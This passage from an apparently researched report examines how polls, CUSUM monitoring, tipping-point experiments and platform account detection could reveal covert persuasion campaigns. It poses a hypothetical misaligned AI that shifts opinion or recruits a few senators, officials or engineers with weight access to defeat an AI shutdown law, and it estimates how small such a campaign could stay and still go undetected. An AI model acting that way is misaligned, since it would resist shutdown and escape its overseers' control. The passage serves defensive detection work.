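The second assumption is the least realistic. If opinion was already drifting, the analyst would have to show that the slope had changed. To detect a change of half a point a month, the analyst would need about 13 polls from before the campaign began and 13 from after it began, even if the starting date were known.

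The test detects a slower campaign after a smaller total shift, but much later. If opinion moved a tenth of a point a month, detection would take 29 polls, or more than two years, and the total shift would be 2.8 points. The experiments described earlier suggest that many campaigns would stop shifting opinion well before that.

### Adding up small deviations

A trend test works best when the analyst decides in advance how many polls to wait for. Rerunning it every month makes a false alarm more likely. Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitoring avoids this problem because it is designed to be checked every time new data arrive.

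The analyst starts with a baseline, such as average support over several earlier years. Each month, they subtract the baseline and a small allowance for noise from the new poll result, then add the difference to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. If it crosses a set limit, it triggers a warning. A second total tracks drops below the baseline in the same way.

The table applies this to the half-point trend, with an allowance of 0.8 points (half a standard error) and a limit of 7.9 points (five standard errors). It assumes every poll is exactly right.

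| Month | Points above baseline | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 8.7 |

The alarm sounds in month seven, after opinion has shifted 3.5 points. Real polls would scatter around these values, so the alarm could come somewhat earlier or later. If opinion never moved, these settings would produce a false alarm about once every 39 years.

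CUSUM works best on small, lasting shifts. *Real Time Sentiment Change Detection of Twitter Data Streams* (2018) notes that it detects them more efficiently than the older Shewhart charts. Lowering the limit gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Some delay is unavoidable. In a simulated example from *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a tutorial by the statistical software maker JMP, the average shifts at sample 36 and the chart raises the alarm at sample 43.

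The method is just as sensitive to small, lasting polling errors. If a pollster changed how it recruited respondents and began overstating support by 2 points, the total would grow by 1.2 a month and cross the limit in the seventh month, even though nobody had changed their mind.

### Opinion that never stands still

Public opinion is never perfectly constant, so standard monitoring methods can also raise an alarm over changes that are real but don't matter. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the blood sugar of a volunteer with diabetes. Four standard methods all raised an alarm while every reading was still in the normal range.

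The new method checks whether the average has left a tolerance band around its starting value, and it keeps running after an alarm. In a test on 625 German polls from April 2020 to the end of 2022, the four standard methods each stopped within the first 35 polls of the monitoring period, one of them after a single poll, and so missed the larger swings that followed. The new method kept detecting changes in support for the Christian Democrats and the Greens, between 13 and 105 days after the date it estimated for each change.

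Those delays are probably close to the shortest that public polling allows, because Germany had a new poll every two or three days. Even so, the warnings left little time to act. The method dated a change in support for both the Christian Democrats and the Greens to August 1, 2021. It detected the Christian Democrats' change on August 26 and the Greens' on September 12, two weeks before the national election.

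Bastian and colleagues also matched the changes to news events, though they stressed that this was not a political analysis. They linked a fall in Christian Democratic support, dated to February 15, to a longer lockdown announced on February 10 and corruption allegations on February 25. The allegations came ten days after the estimated start of the fall. The estimate could be off by that much, but an analyst can find a plausible event near almost any date, and could just as easily attribute a shift to a covert campaign.

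### Watching a hundred issues

Nobody knows which attitude a campaign will target, so a warning system would have to track many, and each one adds to the risk of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% among the issues. With 100 issues, each gets 0.05%. A change must then exceed 3.48 standard errors to count as significant, up from 1.96. For two polls of 1,000 people, the minimum detectable change rises from 6.3 points to

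(3.48 + 0.84) × 2.24 = 9.7 points

The stricter standard weakens the trend test less because extra polls can make up for it. The table is again based on an assumed shift of half a point a month.

| Conditions | Monthly polls needed | Points moved by then |
|---|---|---|
| One issue, sampling error only | 10 | 4.5 |
| 100 issues, sampling error only | 14 | 6.5 |
| One issue, total error twice as large | 16 | 7.5 |
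| 100 issues, total error twice as large | 21 | 10 |

Analysts could instead accept more false alarms and check each one with a new poll. At the usual 5% significance level, 100 unchanging issues would produce about five false alarms, and polling again on five questions is cheap. Analysts should compare the new poll with an average of several earlier ones, because if the original baseline happened to be too low, every later poll would seem to confirm the rise.

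Polls on different subjects can share an error, so movement on several issues at once is weaker evidence of a campaign than it seems. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between the polling biases in a state's races for different offices. If people who distrust AI became less willing to answer surveys, support for AI companies, AI rights and data centers could all appear to rise.

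### Smaller than a warning, large enough to win

Much smaller shifts than these can decide a close vote. In 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, so the result would have been different if two in every hundred voters had switched from Leave to Remain. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of just over half a point is enough to reverse a one-point margin.

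Elections attract far more polls than most issues. Averaging 20 polls of 1,000 people before a suspected campaign and 20 after it would lower the minimum detectable change from 6.3 points to 1.4, if sampling error were the only problem. But polls also share a bias that averaging doesn't remove, which Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate averaged 1.2 points in presidential races and 2.1 in Senate races. If that bias changed during the suspected campaign, it could hide a decisive shift or look like one.

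A detectable shift may also be unimportant. If support for the shutdown law fell from 80% to 74%, pollsters would probably notice, but the law would remain popular. A warning system based only on the size of a shift will therefore not be sensitive enough on evenly divided questions, where half a point can decide the outcome.

### A few people in the right places

A misaligned AI might not need to persuade the public. If a senate of 100 members supported the shutdown law by 52 to 48, the AI could defeat it by persuading three supporters to vote against it. An engineer with access to a model's weights, or an official who decides when to use the shutdown power, could be more useful to the AI than a million sympathetic citizens.

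National surveys would miss this kind of recruitment. Suppose an AI won over 500 officials, engineers and activists among roughly 240 million adult American citizens. A random poll of 1,000 would have about one chance in 500 of including any of them. Even if it did, one unusual answer would give the pollster no reason to suspect a campaign.

Even surveying everyone in the target group could miss a covert campaign. Suppose a regulator has 400 employees and all of them answer two surveys, so there is no sampling error. If 40 of them change their answers for their own reasons, chance would often produce a net shift of six people in one direction. If an AI persuaded another 12, the resulting 3-point shift would fall just short of statistical significance. Employees the AI had recruited might also lie. Records of who talked to the AI and colleagues' reports of odd behavior would probably reveal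 more than a survey.

### Can a committed minority tip everyone else?

A small group can also matter because other people follow it. In some models, a committed minority, which promotes an alternative and never wavers, has little effect until it reaches a critical size called the tipping point. Most other people then switch. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) traces the idea partly to Mark Granovetter's 1978 model, in which each person acts once enough others have.

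The best-known experiment is reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, and both partners suggested a name for a pictured face. The partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people secretly working for them, who always used a different name.

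In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others switched, and in some groups everyone did. In one pair of groups, one extra person in the minority made the difference between failure and success.

If real opinion behaved like this, the size of an early shift would poorly predict what came next. A survey of ordinary members would find a few converts, many of whom soon changed back, whether the minority was far below the tipping point or one person short of it. Centola and colleagues mention covert influence as a possible application, citing research on people the Chinese government encouraged to anonymously shift the tone of online discussions.

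But the experiment concerned conventions, which people follow mainly because others do. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they lost money whenever they disagreed. A voter who dislikes the shutdown law faces no such penalty in a secret ballot. The result may apply better to what people feel able to say in public, for example whether they would be embarrassed to argue that an AI has rights. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure.

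Other estimates vary widely. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5% to 40%. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) cites real-world accounts of minorities as small as 0.3% changing language, politics and society. The lowest figures are hard to interpret because a real minority often succeeds when events are already moving people toward its position.

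Models suggest several reasons for the variation. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), the critical size depends on how many people talk at once, and it can be very small when people are reluctant to change their views. In *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), people with longer memories are harder to tip, and a minority just above the critical size takes longer to succeed than a larger one. That delay would give investigators time to find the accounts before most people switched.

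If a covert campaign needed a quarter of adult American citizens, it would have to fake 60 million people, which is far too many. Three in a thousand is 720,000, which a large swarm could reach, though that many fake people would not be easy to hide. As with the simulated forum described earlier, a campaign could reach the required share much more easily in a small community, where national polls are least useful.

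### Tipping populations of AI agents

A committed minority of AI agents can also get the others to change a convention. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the size of the minority needed to replace an established name depended on which name was established. One population of Llama models abandoned a weak name without any committed minority.

Flint and colleagues mapped these differences for four small open-weight models. In a population of DeepSeek agents, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but reversing the change required more than 63% of the agents to be committed. Switching the population to an intermediate word first sometimes made a difficult change easier, but fewer than 10% of these two-step routes reduced the total number of committed agents needed.

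These agents were choosing words in a game, so the percentages are weak evidence about political opinion. But the experiments suggest two problems for monitors. If assistants that talk to each other settled on a new way of describing the shutdown law, their answers to users could change before the results of any public survey did. A campaign might also move opinion in stages, for example from "governments may shut down any AI" to "they should consult the developer first" and then to "the AI should have a right of appeal." A poll with questions only about the right of appeal would miss the move from the first position to the second.

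### Which tool would warn first?

Investigators who look for accounts can act before opinion moves, sometimes before anyone has seen a post. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for posts and for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Requests like these could reveal an operation while its operators are still setting it up.

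Old accounts and images can also provide an early lead. One X account in a second Chinese operation had posted images that accounts from a known 2025 campaign had also shared. This overlap gave investigators a lead, though OpenAI considered it too weak to prove a connection.

However, finding accounts can be slow. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that fact-checkers were already examining a video from the Russian operation Dark Clark in March 2026. The video falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, the operators released a fake recording about water cuts in La Paz, which Bolivia's government had to deny. OpenAI published its findings in October, though it may have closed the accounts earlier.

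The table compares when each tool could first give warning with how long a warning took in practice.

| Tool | Earliest possible warning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's monitoring | While operators are planning or drafting | Dark Clark: known hoax by March, public report in October |
| Platform's search for fake accounts | When linked accounts are opened | Suspected Chinese accounts on X: data center posts in January, X's disclosure in late August |
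| Coordination networks | After enough posts to compare | Telegram experiment: campaigns lasting two weeks |
| Narrative tracking | When a story passes the tracker's minimum size | *Specious Sites*: at least 25 articles |
| Repeated tests of a chatbot | At the first test after an abrupt change | Grok: users noticed within a day |
| Polls every few days | After opinion has moved | German parties: 13 to 105 days after the estimated change |
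| Monthly polls of 1,000 | After opinion has moved | Half-point trend: about seven to nine months |

As usually happens, the Data Center Bandwagon campaign was public knowledge before pollsters had finished measuring the shift in opinion that some people later blamed on it. OpenAI published its report on the campaign on June 10, 2026. The survey wave that found 61% of Americans opposed to local data centers began on June 16, according to Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn't Create America's Data-Center Revolt* (2026).

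The order could be different for a misaligned AI that persuaded people through its own conversations. If its developer wasn't checking those conversations, the first sign might be a shift in opinion polls.

### What better data would gain

Larger surveys and panels would detect the half-point trend sooner. The table shows when each design would usually detect it, counting only sampling error. The panel figures assume that people's answers are as consistent as in the earlier examples.

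| People surveyed each month | Polls needed | Points moved by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new people | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 new people | 5 | 2.0 |
| Panel of 1,000 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Panel of 10,000 | 3 | 1.0 |

Interviewing the same panel of 1,000 people every month works nearly as well here as interviewing 10,000 new people each month. At $20 an interview, the panel would cost $240,000 a year and the new samples $2.4 million. Finding that many new people would also be hard. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* describes a set of election polls that took nearly 500,000 calls to about 410,000 voters, of whom roughly 1% responded. At that rate, a pollster would have to contact about a million people every month to interview 10,000.

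Targeted samples help most when investigators already know where to look. A campaign that moved opinion by 10 points in one city of 20,000 would not show up in national polls, but two polls of 1,000 residents would usually detect it. Without a lead, pollsters would have to survey many such cities and again correct for multiple comparisons. With 100 cities, each wave would take 100,000 interviews, and the minimum detectable change in each city would rise to 9.7 points.

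Linking survey responses to data on what each panel member saw would improve detection the most. Suppose a campaign reaches 5% of adults and moves their support for the shutdown law by 5 points. National support would shift by a quarter of a point, which would take a panel of about 125,000 people to detect. If researchers knew which panel members had seen the campaign, they could compare about 630 of them with 630 who hadn't, and would usually detect the 5-point difference. The exposure data would also help with attribution, although the problem of self-selection would remain.

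Researchers could make this comparison only after someone had identified the campaign's posts, so surveys and account detection are more useful together than alone. Pollsters can use a platform's list of fake accounts to work out whose opinions to compare, and an existing survey panel provides opinions from before the campaign.

The privacy objection is serious. A file that links people's names, political opinions and reading habits could help a government find its critics, or help someone plan the next persuasion campaign. What someone reads can also reveal an illness or a sexual orientation. People who agreed to share their own feeds might also expose friends who hadn't agreed.

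Researchers don't need most of that information. A platform could check which consenting panel members had seen the campaign's posts and return only a coded yes or no for each. An independent body could then combine these codes with the survey answers and publish averages for large groups. This would prevent researchers from browsing people's feeds, but they would have to trust the platform to report exposure accurately. Chatbot conversations are harder because someone must first decide which of the chatbot's answers were persuasive, which may require reading them.

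Panel members also have to consent to sharing their data before a suspicious shift appears. If they were asked only afterward, the people whom the campaign had made most distrustful might refuse, and the platform might already have deleted the records.
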